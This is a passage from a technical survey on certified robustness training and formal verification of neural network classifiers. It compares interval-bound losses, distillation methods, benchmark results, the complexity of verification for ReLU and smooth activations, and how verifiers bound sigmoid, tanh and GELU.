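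With two classes, MTL-IBP is at least as large as CC-IBP because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margin, and CC-IBP is at least as large as Exp-IBP because the logarithm of the cross-entropy is concave. The same α also has a different effect in each loss. In the example, the gradient of MTL-IBP with respect to the IBP margin is about three times as large as that of CC-IBP and 25 times as large as that of Exp-IBP. This is consistent with De Palma's weights for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which were 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP.

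De Palma, Bunel and others (2024) identified what these losses have in common and called them expressive. A loss with a parameter α is expressive if

- it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the certified loss at α = 1;
- it lies between those two losses for every α in between;
- it is continuous in α and increases with it.

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and SABR (with λ as its parameter) meet these conditions. IBP-R fails them because no weight on its area term makes its loss equal the IBP loss. The older mixture of ordinary and certified losses, weighted by κ, also fails because it starts from the loss on the unperturbed image.

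Researchers don't always follow the definition strictly. For an allowed radius of 2/255, De Palma ran the attack over a box with 2.1 times that radius. The attacked input may then lie outside the allowed set, and its loss can exceed the worst-case loss within that set.

The best value of α depends strongly on the radius. For both CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, De Palma used 0.5 at 8/255, but 0.01 or less at the smaller radii, where training is close to purely adversarial. If α is too small, certified accuracy suffers. When *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 in its own loss on Tiny ImageNet, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

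The choice among the three formulas seems to matter less. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, MTL-IBP did slightly better for high certified accuracy and CC-IBP for high standard accuracy, with Exp-IBP a little behind. At 8/255, all three performed about equally, with MTL-IBP slightly ahead.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Two methods from 2026 use adversarially trained networks as teachers, because these are more accurate than certifiable networks. In distillation, a network in training (the student) learns to match the outputs or internal values of a finished network (the teacher). Both methods use the same architecture for teacher and student and aim to pass on some of the teacher's accuracy, whereas distillation is usually used to compress a large network into a small one.

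CC-Dist, by De Palma, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. The term compares the student's features, the values entering its last affine layer, with the teacher's. For each feature, it mixes the student's value on the attacked input with both ends of the student's IBP interval, using the same α as CC-IBP, which gives a short interval around the attacked value. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the unperturbed image to the farther end of that interval. CC-Dist sums these penalties over all w features and multiplies the sum by 5/w.

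Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's attacked value is 0.8, its IBP interval is [0, 3], and α = 0.05. The mixed interval is [0.76, 0.91], and the penalty is 0.24² ≈ 0.058. With α = 0 the penalty would be 0.04, and with α = 1 it would be 4. A small α therefore trains the student to match the teacher's value on attacked inputs, while a large α mostly penalises wide intervals.

De Palma trained each network six times with and without the distillation term. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the term raised average standard accuracy from 79.83 to 81.59 percent and certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, standard accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, but certified accuracy changed by only 0.16 points, well within the uncertainty. Similar terms raised the standard accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R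 by about 1.4 to 1.8 points at 2/255. De Palma also reports that CC-Dist worked with another architecture and another activation function.

AD-CERT, introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keeps the teacher away from the certified bounds. Its loss is

(1 − α)·KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α·ℓ(m_IBP),

where P denotes a network's class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The student sees the attacked image and the teacher sees the original. The gradients are the same as those of MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label.

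This gives the attack part of the loss a finite target. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the best margin for the student is log 9 ≈ 2.2. At a margin of 3, the distillation term reduces the margin, whereas an ordinary adversarial loss would still increase it. The paper suggests that this makes the loss smoother. But the distillation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not strictly meet the definition of an expressive loss.

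The AD-CERT paper records its teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero because, for each teacher, the verifier failed to prove any of the first 10 samples within 1,000 seconds. Ten images are too few to establish this. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images and certified almost none on CIFAR-10, but 17.4 percent on Tiny ImageNet. If a network had that certified accuracy, the verifier would fail on all of ten random images about 15 percent of the time.

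The students gain certificates but lose some of the teacher's accuracy. At 2/255, the AD-CERT student has 79.21 percent standard accuracy, compared with 88.67 percent for its teacher. At 8/255, the gap widens to almost 20 points, although the student's accuracy under attack is only 5.3 points lower than the teacher's.

Much of AD-CERT's gain over CC-IBP may come from using a teacher's probabilities as labels, whether or not the teacher is robust, though the measured differences are small. At 8/255, certified accuracy was 34.80 percent for CC-IBP without a teacher, 35.37 percent for AD-CERT with an ordinary teacher, and 35.85 percent for AD-CERT with an adversarially trained teacher.

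### Published accuracies and a rerun of CC-Dist

The table gives standard and certified accuracy in percent. All networks use the same seven-layer convolutional architecture with ReLU. The figures for the first five rows come from *CTBENCH*, and those for CC-Dist and AD-CERT come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
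| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS or STAPS, whichever certified more | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

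Combining attacks with bounds improves results substantially at the two smaller radii. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's standard accuracy is over 11 points higher than IBP's, and its certified accuracy is over 8 points higher. TAPS and STAPS do not outperform MTL-IBP on any of the three benchmarks, although they take much more compute to train.

Neither distillation method is better overall in the published figures. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every column, but leads CC-Dist by less than half a point each time. CC-Dist's standard accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points higher.

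*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a much larger difference when both methods run in the same software with the same teacher and verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20 percent in that comparison, 5.4 points more than CC-Dist at 59.80 percent. The published CC-Dist result was 64.60 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, CC-Dist fell from the published 27.88 percent to 23.57 percent in the rerun.

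This is weak evidence that AD-CERT is the better method. The rerun used hyperparameters chosen for AD-CERT, although the weight α and the L1 penalty matched those in the original CC-Dist experiments. The paper describes the teacher as the main remaining difference and acknowledges that more tuning could narrow the gap. De Palma had trained the CIFAR-10 teachers for 30 epochs, whereas the standard schedule in the shared software has 240. In a separate test at 8/255, using a teacher trained on the short schedule raised CC-Dist's certified accuracy from 33.75 to 34.81 percent. There was no such test at 2/255, where the discrepancy is largest.

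The rerun network at 2/255 also had almost the same standard accuracy as the original, and its accuracy under attack was less than one point lower. It was therefore about as robust as the original when measured by attacks, but harder to verify. Changing the teacher or a few settings can evidently affect certified accuracy far more than standard accuracy or accuracy under attack.

### CTBENCH and the Pareto fronts

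*CTBENCH* was an earlier attempt to make such comparisons fair. It implemented the main methods in one library and tuned each by grid search, with up to 250 evaluations. This raised the certified accuracy of most methods above their published values, but often lowered their standard accuracy. At 2/255, for example, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 63.24 to 64.41 percent, while its standard accuracy fell from 80.11 to 78.82 percent.

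Kaulen and colleagues compared whole Pareto fronts rather than one configuration per method. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration improves one of the two accuracies without lowering the other.

IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP were tuned with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. Each method had three runs of 100 trials per benchmark. The search covered the learning rate, training schedule, L1 penalty, training radius, attack settings and the weights specific to each method. During the search, fast incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy. A complete verifier then checked the most promising networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

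The table shows the configurations that the paper compares with *CTBENCH*, again as standard and certified accuracy in percent.

| Retuned method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
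| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The older methods improved. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of standard accuracy and four of certified accuracy over its results in *CTBENCH*. On Tiny ImageNet, plain IBP gained more than five points of standard accuracy and almost two of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of this to κ, the weight on the ordinary loss. Later work had dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss, but IBP and CROWN-IBP did best with it, and IBP also benefited from longer schedules. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, keeping more of the linear-relaxation bound until the end of training, as Zhang and colleagues had done, also helped.

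Tuning also changes how distillation compares with other methods. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67 percent, 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with nearly the same standard accuracy. Another SABR configuration exceeds AD-CERT on both measures, with 40.61 percent standard and 28.86 percent certified accuracy. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, retuned plain IBP certifies 94.00 percent and AD-CERT 93.98 percent. AD-CERT still has the highest certified accuracy of these ReLU networks at both CIFAR-10 radii. But Kaulen and colleagues did not retune CC-Dist or AD-CERT, so a fair comparison would require running the same search for them.

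### Small differences at 8/255

At 8/255, the certified accuracies of IBP, SABR, TAPS or STAPS and MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH* range from 35.25 to 35.41 percent, a difference of 16 images in 10,000. Shi and colleagues certified 34.97 percent with IBP in 2021, so AD-CERT's 35.84 percent is an improvement of less than one point in five years. Standard accuracy has risen more, from 48.94 to 53.69 percent.

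All four retuned methods contribute to the combined Pareto front at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues, who did the retuning, report that IBP and CROWN-IBP do best where standard accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. The configurations they tabulate do not show that advantage for IBP and CROWN-IBP. For example, a CROWN-IBP network has 55.11 percent standard accuracy and 33.77 percent certified accuracy, while an MTL-IBP network has 55.29 and 34.49 percent. Any advantage of the older methods must therefore lie elsewhere on the front.

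Many published differences are also smaller than the variation between training runs. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected configurations with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they treat differences smaller than 0.5 points from earlier results as insignificant. By this criterion, AD-CERT's leads over the published CC-Dist result at 8/255 and over MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH* are insignificant. However, three AD-CERT runs at 8/255 averaged 35.78 percent with little variation, 0.7 points above the mean of De Palma's six CC-Dist runs.

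De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius, because SortNet, which does not use ReLU, certifies more images there. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it, since the compared methods also share IBP bounds and nearly the same architecture.

### Tuning on the test images

Most of these accuracies are probably higher than the networks would reach on new images, because researchers still tune on the test images, as they did for IBP-R. De Palma did so for CC-Dist, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable.

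To measure the effect of tuning on test images, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. Tuning on the test images gave a better Pareto front for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well the networks generalise. If the final networks were also trained on only the remaining four fifths, part of the gap would come from having less data.

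Their own search ranks networks by incomplete verification, which works well only if complete verification gives a similar ranking. At 8/255, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.84 for every method. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it was only 0.33, based on ten networks already on the front. The search may therefore have missed good configurations at small radii, where branch-and-bound contributes most.

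Reducing the verifier's time limit did much less harm. On CIFAR-10, cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the final fronts unchanged. For SABR at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours. Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

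## Why certifiable networks were mostly ReLU networks

Almost every result so far comes from a network with ReLU activations, probably in part because tools and benchmarks strongly favoured ReLU at first. They still do to some extent. Complete verification also limits the choice of activation, but it needs a piecewise linear function rather than ReLU in particular. Sound bounds have never required ReLU.

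### Sound bounds without ReLU

The IBP method described above works with any increasing activation. Suppose tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, replaces ReLU in the two-neuron example. Each neuron's input still lies in [−2, 2], so IBP gives y ≤ 2·tanh(2) ≈ 1.93, while the true maximum is 2·tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. With a constant score of 2.5 for the correct class, this bound proves the prediction safe, whereas the ReLU bound did not.

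Some of the earliest certificates for neural networks did not depend on ReLU. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) lists two of them among certified training methods, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018). Both limit how fast the margin can change as the input changes, which requires a bound on the activation's slope but does not depend on its exact shape.

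To compute such a certificate for the two-neuron example, let s₁ and s₂ be the slopes of the two activations at some input. The gradient of y is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂), and the absolute values of its entries add up to twice the larger slope. ReLU and tanh both have slopes between 0 and 1, so this sum is at most 2. Since y = 0 at the centre of the box and each coordinate changes by at most 1, y ≤ 2 for either activation. For ReLU, this bound is the exact maximum, whereas IBP and linear relaxation both gave looser bounds.

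With many neurons, finding the worst combination of slopes is a hard problem. Raghunathan and co-authors relaxed it to a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix, and trained on the dual of that program. Their method covered only networks with one hidden layer, and Hein and Andriushchenko also derived their neural-network guarantee for one hidden layer. The certificates from these early methods were valid for smooth activations, but the methods became less common because they didn't extend to deep networks.

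### Exact encodings of ReLU

Complete verification of ReLU networks works because only linear constraints remain once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) built this case distinction into the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex postpones the choice between cases to avoid trying every combination. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets these variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation.

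For a network with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and y = h₁ + h₂, suppose the search must determine whether some x in [0, 1] gives a y in [0.5, 1]. All variables start at zero. The search first raises y to 0.5, which forces h₁ to 0.5. The input of the first neuron is still zero, so its ReLU relation no longer holds. Raising that input to 0.5 repairs the relation and sets x to 0.5. The second neuron now has input −0.5 and output 0, which satisfies its ReLU relation, so the search has found a solution without splitting any neuron. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split a neuron only after repairing it five times.

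Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two general-purpose solvers answered none, two others answered two each, and the commercial linear programming solver Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. Realistic safety properties took much longer. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and over 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, so most of the 300 ReLUs never needed splitting.

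The Reluplex algorithm is complete, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

Mixed-integer programming, introduced above, expresses the same choice as a variable that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output h, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a and the constraints

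h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), h ≤ u·a, a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 1, the first and third constraints give h = z. If a = 0, the second and fourth give h = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU graph exactly. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they become the triangle relaxation. In the two-neuron example, requiring each a to be 0 or 1 lowers the upper bound on y from 3 to the true maximum of 2.

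Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with over 100,000 ReLUs in this way. Most neurons need no variable a because they are stable over the small box of allowed inputs. On an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, verification at a radius of 0.1 took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and at least half the images required no branching. When the solver computed the neurons' ranges over all valid images instead of the small box, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the mean number of search nodes rose from about 2 to 650.

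The encoding requires every layer to be piecewise linear, and many layers besides ReLU are. Tjeng and colleagues give a similar encoding for max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, and cite general formulations for piecewise-linear functions. Leaky ReLU, for example, needs only a different slope on the negative side.

### Why the encoding fails for curves

A verifier can represent a ReLU neuron exactly by splitting its input range at zero, because the function is linear on each side. Splitting the range of a tanh neuron leaves curved pieces. The verifier can enclose each piece in a narrow strip around the straight line joining its end points, but some error always remains. On a piece of length w, tanh deviates from that line by at most about 0.096·w². Cutting [−2, 2] into k equal pieces therefore gives an error of at most about 1.54/k², so 40 pieces guarantee an error below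 0.001.

A mixed-integer program built from such strips is still sound, but it may fail to prove a property that holds only narrowly. One remedy is to refine the pieces whenever the program returns a false counterexample. Katz and colleagues describe a verifier by Pulina and Tacchella that did this for networks using the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The verifier predates Reluplex by several years, so verification research did not begin with ReLU, but it could handle at most 20 hidden neurons.

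Refinement eventually settles every case in which the smallest margin is not zero. If the margin is positive, the strips become narrow enough to prove it, and if it is negative, the search reaches an input that the network misclassifies. If the margin is exactly zero, refinement may run forever, because no finite precision can distinguish zero from a tiny positive or negative number. A ReLU network with rational weights avoids this problem because its smallest margin over a box with rational corners is a rational number that exact arithmetic can compute.

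### Complexity by activation

Complexity theory makes the difference between ReLU and smooth activations precise. The usual verification problem is to decide whether some allowed input produces an output in a given region, such as the region where a wrong class scores highest. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to check, but the problem is as hard as any other whose solutions are quick to check.

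The hardness proof by Katz and colleagues turns a logical puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a clause with the entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The n clause outputs add up to n exactly when every clause holds, so deciding whether the network can output n solves the puzzle.

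The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, so the value ½ could satisfy both a clause and its opposite. To exclude such values, Katz and colleagues require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for a small ε. This does not exclude x = ½, where the expression is 0. The condition ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 does work, because on [0, 1] it holds only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A proof of NP-completeness must also show that solutions are quick to check. They are quick to check given a list of which neurons are active and which are inactive, because only a linear program then remains. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that the problem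 is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer.

For sigmoid and tanh, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always give the exact answer. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect this to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether this remains true if the statements can also contain the exponential function, and the question is still open.

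An algorithm for Tarski's problem would settle sigmoid and tanh networks, because both functions are fractions of exponentials. The equation y = sigmoid(x), for instance, is the same as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ. The converse requires building the exponential function out of activations. Isac and colleagues use the identity

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln(x), for 0 < x < 1.

The logarithm then gives multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b). But the term ln(1 + x) comes from a third activation, ln(1 + ReLU(x)), which few networks use. Verification and Tarski's problem are therefore equivalent only for networks that may contain all these activations, and Isac and colleagues leave removing this condition to future work. For networks with sigmoid or tanh alone, the proof shows only that a solution to Tarski's problem would be enough to decide verification. Isac and colleagues also cite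 an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer.

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) credits Wurm with showing that verification is ∃ℝ-hard for many common nonlinear activations other than ReLU. The class ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals, consists of the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Every problem in NP reduces to this one, and most researchers believe that it is harder than NP.

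Since ab = ½((a + b)² − a² − b²), a network whose activation is the square function can multiply, so it can encode any system of polynomial equations. Some of these systems, such as x² = 2, have no rational solution, so a verifier cannot always write a solution down as a fraction and check it.

All these difficulties concern exact answers. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete for every activation with a bounded slope if the answer may be off by a small tolerance. Bournez and colleagues prove a related result for networks with at most six neurons per layer. For a tolerance δ, their verifier must answer

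- yes, if some allowed input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region;
- no, if every output stays more than 2δ away from it.

The verifier may give either answer when the closest output is between δ and 2δ from the forbidden region. A "no" proves safety because the verifier must never give it when an output comes within δ of the region, but a "yes" shows only that some output comes within 2δ, which may not be an error.

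The theorem assumes that the activation is continuous, is not a polynomial, and has a continuous, non-zero derivative around at least one point. An algorithm must also be able to compute the activation, and a bound on its slope over any bounded interval, in polynomial time. ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) all qualify, but the square function does not because it is a polynomial.

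| Activation | Exact verification | Verification with tolerance δ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid or tanh | Decidable for one hidden layer, open in general | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and ln(1 + ReLU(x)) together | Equivalent to Tarski's open problem | NP-complete |
| Square | ∃ℝ-hard | Not covered by Bournez and colleagues |

The theoretical advantage of ReLU thus disappears if a small tolerance is acceptable. But NP-completeness describes only the worst case, so tanh networks could still be harder to verify in practice than ReLU networks of the same size.

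Even for ReLU networks, exact verification is decidable only under certain conditions. Bournez and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a network's output ever reaches a given region if the output is fed back as the next input an unlimited number of times, as in a simple control loop. The results in the table also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas deployed networks use rounded numbers. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying certain bit-level properties of quantized networks, which store their values with only a few bits, is PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP.

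### Tools and benchmarks

According to Isac and colleagues, early verification tools focused almost entirely on piecewise-linear networks. The 2025 results of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, show how far this had changed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools and 25 benchmarks. The table lists the tools by their place in the main track and summarises how their developers describe them.

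| Tool | Activations and benchmarks | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions and others | Branch-and-bound for general nonlinearities |
| NeuralSAT | Entered all benchmarks in the main track | Proof search modelled on logic solvers |
| PyRAT | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor and others | Sound for all of these, complete only for ReLU |
| CORA | Entered two benchmarks with sigmoid | Encloses all possible outputs |
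| NNV | Entered all benchmarks in the main track | Exact where possible, with a probabilistic mode for large networks |
| nnenum | Built for ReLU networks | Complete for ReLU |
| SobolBox | Any, because it only samples outputs | Finds counterexamples, but its claims of safety are unsound |

At least five of the seven tools therefore attempted networks with sigmoid layers, though entering a benchmark doesn't mean a tool solved it. Only PyRAT and nnenum are explicitly claimed to be complete, and only for ReLU networks.

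Eight of the 25 benchmarks contain smooth nonlinearities. Four have sigmoid layers, one of them together with trigonometric functions. Three use vision transformers, which contain the smooth softmax function, and one has squaring layers. A ninth benchmark uses the sign function, which is piecewise constant but jumps at zero. The remaining 16 are piecewise linear, nearly always with ReLU. Smooth nonlinearities were also less common among the benchmarks that participants preferred. A benchmark needed votes from at least half the participants to enter the main track, where 4 of the 16 contain smooth functions, compared with 4 of the 9 in the extended track.

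Even these counts overstate how many of the networks have smooth activations. In the power-grid benchmark, the prediction network uses only ReLU. The sigmoid and trigonometric functions are in a second part, which the developers added to check physical constraints that the competition's property format could not express. None of the 25 entries lists tanh.

The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made one benchmark fit ReLU. The task is to verify whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable, but the drone's equations of motion are not piecewise linear. The team replaced them with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that the verifier only had to handle ReLU nonlinearities. A proof for this benchmark therefore holds for the approximation, but not necessarily for the original equations.

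These gaps in the tools also affect research on training. The losses that combine attacks with IBP bounds leave much of the proof to branch-and-bound, and Shi and colleagues point out that most work on branch-and-bound had assumed piecewise-linear networks. A tanh network trained with the same loss would probably have had lower certified accuracy simply because the verifier was weaker. Researchers comparing training methods therefore had good reason to stay with ReLU.

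This practice continued in 2026, when De Palma presented the gains from distillation as a result for ReLU networks.

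## Bounding activation functions other than ReLU

To bound a network with a different activation function, a verifier needs the function's range over an interval of inputs and two straight lines that enclose its graph on that interval, just as it does for ReLU. The function's shape determines how to find the range and the lines, and how much it helps to split the interval later.

### Intervals for functions that rise and fall

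Evaluating the end points of an input interval is enough to bound an increasing function, but GELU and SiLU are not increasing everywhere. GELU(x) is x times the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU(x) is x·sigmoid(x). As x increases through negative values, both functions fall below zero and then rise.

GELU is about −0.05 at x = −2 and 0 at x = 0, but between them it falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75. An interval built from the end points alone would exclude this minimum, so every bound computed from it could be false. IBP must therefore also evaluate the function wherever its slope is zero inside the input interval. GELU has one such point, SiLU has one near x = −1.28, where its value is about −0.28, and sine has one at every odd multiple of π/2. Once these points are known, evaluating the function at them adds negligible computation.

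### Tangents and chords for S-shaped functions

Sigmoid and tanh are convex (curving upwards) to the left of zero and concave (curving downwards) to the right. On a concave interval, any tangent is an upper bound on the function, and the chord joining the end points is a lower bound. On a convex interval, the two are reversed. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes CROWN's bounding rules in these terms, with a third case for intervals that contain zero.

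In that third case, a tangent on the concave side may cut through the curve further left. CROWN therefore draws the upper line from the left end point so that it is tangent to the curve on the right, and finds the tangent point by binary search. It draws the lower line from the right end point in the same way, tangent to the curve on the left. For tanh on [−2, 2], the upper line touches the curve at z ≈ 0.77 and is about 0.58z + 0.20.

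*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) and its successor, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, derive the tightest concave upper bound for the sigmoid on an interval. The successor proves that this bound is the chord when the sigmoid's slope at the right end is at least the slope of the chord. Otherwise, as the 2020 paper shows, the bound is a straight line from the left end to the point where it touches the curve, and the curve itself from there on. A single line cannot match the curved part, so it leaves some slack even for one neuron. *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* (Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber, 2022) constructs such curved bounds for many common activations, for use in global optimisation.

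Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly matches CROWN on ReLU but bounds S-shaped functions with different lines. When the interval contains zero, both lines have the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two end points. The upper line passes through the curve's right end point and the lower line through its left. On [−2, 2], the upper line for tanh is about 0.07z + 0.82.

The tanh version of the two-neuron example, where the true maximum of y is 1.52, shows the effect of this choice.

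| Method | Upper limit on tanh(z) | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| DeepPoly | 0.07z + 0.82 | 1.79 |
| CROWN | 0.58z + 0.20 | 1.56 |
| Tangent at z = 1 | 0.42z + 0.34 | 1.52 |

CROWN's line is much closer to the curve over most of the interval, but it reaches 1.36 at z = 2, even though tanh never exceeds 1. DeepPoly's upper line never rises above the neuron's interval bound. This difference may be why neither method is better on every network. Shi and colleagues compared them on eight MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh, using the first 100 test images. CROWN verified more images on six of the networks. On the other two, both with tanh, DeepPoly verified 38 and 39 images, while CROWN verified 18 and 24.

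### Tuning the lines

The last row of the table uses the tangent at 1. This line has more slack over the interval as a whole than CROWN's, but it gives the exact maximum of y because both neurons have input 1 at that maximum, where the tangent has no error. So the best line depends on the rest of the network, as the best lower slope does for ReLU.

A verifier can search for the best upper line for tanh on [−2, 2], because every tangent that touches the curve between 0.77 and 2 is a valid one. α,β-CROWN adjusts the touching points of all neurons by gradient steps to tighten the output bound. The bound is sound at every step, so the search can stop at any time. On each of the same eight MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN without splitting verified more images than plain CROWN. On a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, it verified 65 images, compared with 18 for plain CROWN.

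Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, tune the slope instead of the touching point. For the sigmoid σ, an upper line of slope α touches the curve at

t = cosh⁻¹(1/(2α) − 1),

and its intercept is σ(t) − αt. With α = 0.2, for example, t ≈ 0.96 and the line is 0.2z + 0.53. The formula makes every candidate a tangent, so the optimiser only has to keep α within a range computed beforehand for each neuron. A neuron's coefficient in the bound can change sign during the search, and the method then switches from the upper to the lower line.

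Chevalier and colleagues describe earlier sigmoid bounds as fixed or not explicitly tunable to the tightest lines, but Shi and colleagues cite two earlier methods that already tuned the lines for S-shaped functions. The new part is therefore mainly the formula. The tests also used randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers of up to 1,000 neurons. Such tests can show which bound is tighter, but not how many of a trained classifier's predictions it would certify.

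König and colleagues search over only two numbers for the whole network, a starting point s and a multiplier ψ. They start each neuron's touching point at s and multiply it by ψ until the tangent is valid. With s = 0.3 and ψ = 2, the touching point stops at 0.6 for a tanh neuron on [−1, 1] and at 1.2 for one on [−2, 2]. In the two-neuron example, the second tangent gives y ≤ 1.55, which is slightly tighter than the bound from CROWN's choice.

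A general-purpose tool for tuning algorithms picks s and ψ separately for every verification problem. König and colleagues report that this improved the lower bound on the network's output by 25 percent on average over the previous state of the art, and certified some instances that had been unsolved. The average improvement can't be used to predict how many more instances will be certified. For example, raising a margin bound from −4 to −3 is a 25 percent improvement, but the instance remains uncertified because the bound is still negative.

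### Lines for GELU, sine and other shapes

GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that range. An interval entirely on one side of zero contains at most one change of curvature, so the rules for S-shaped functions apply. When the interval contains zero, Shi and colleagues use the chord as the upper line. The lower line can be any tangent whose touching point lies between two limits, which are found by drawing tangents through the two end points of the curve. α,β-CROWN can then tune the touching point as it does for tanh.

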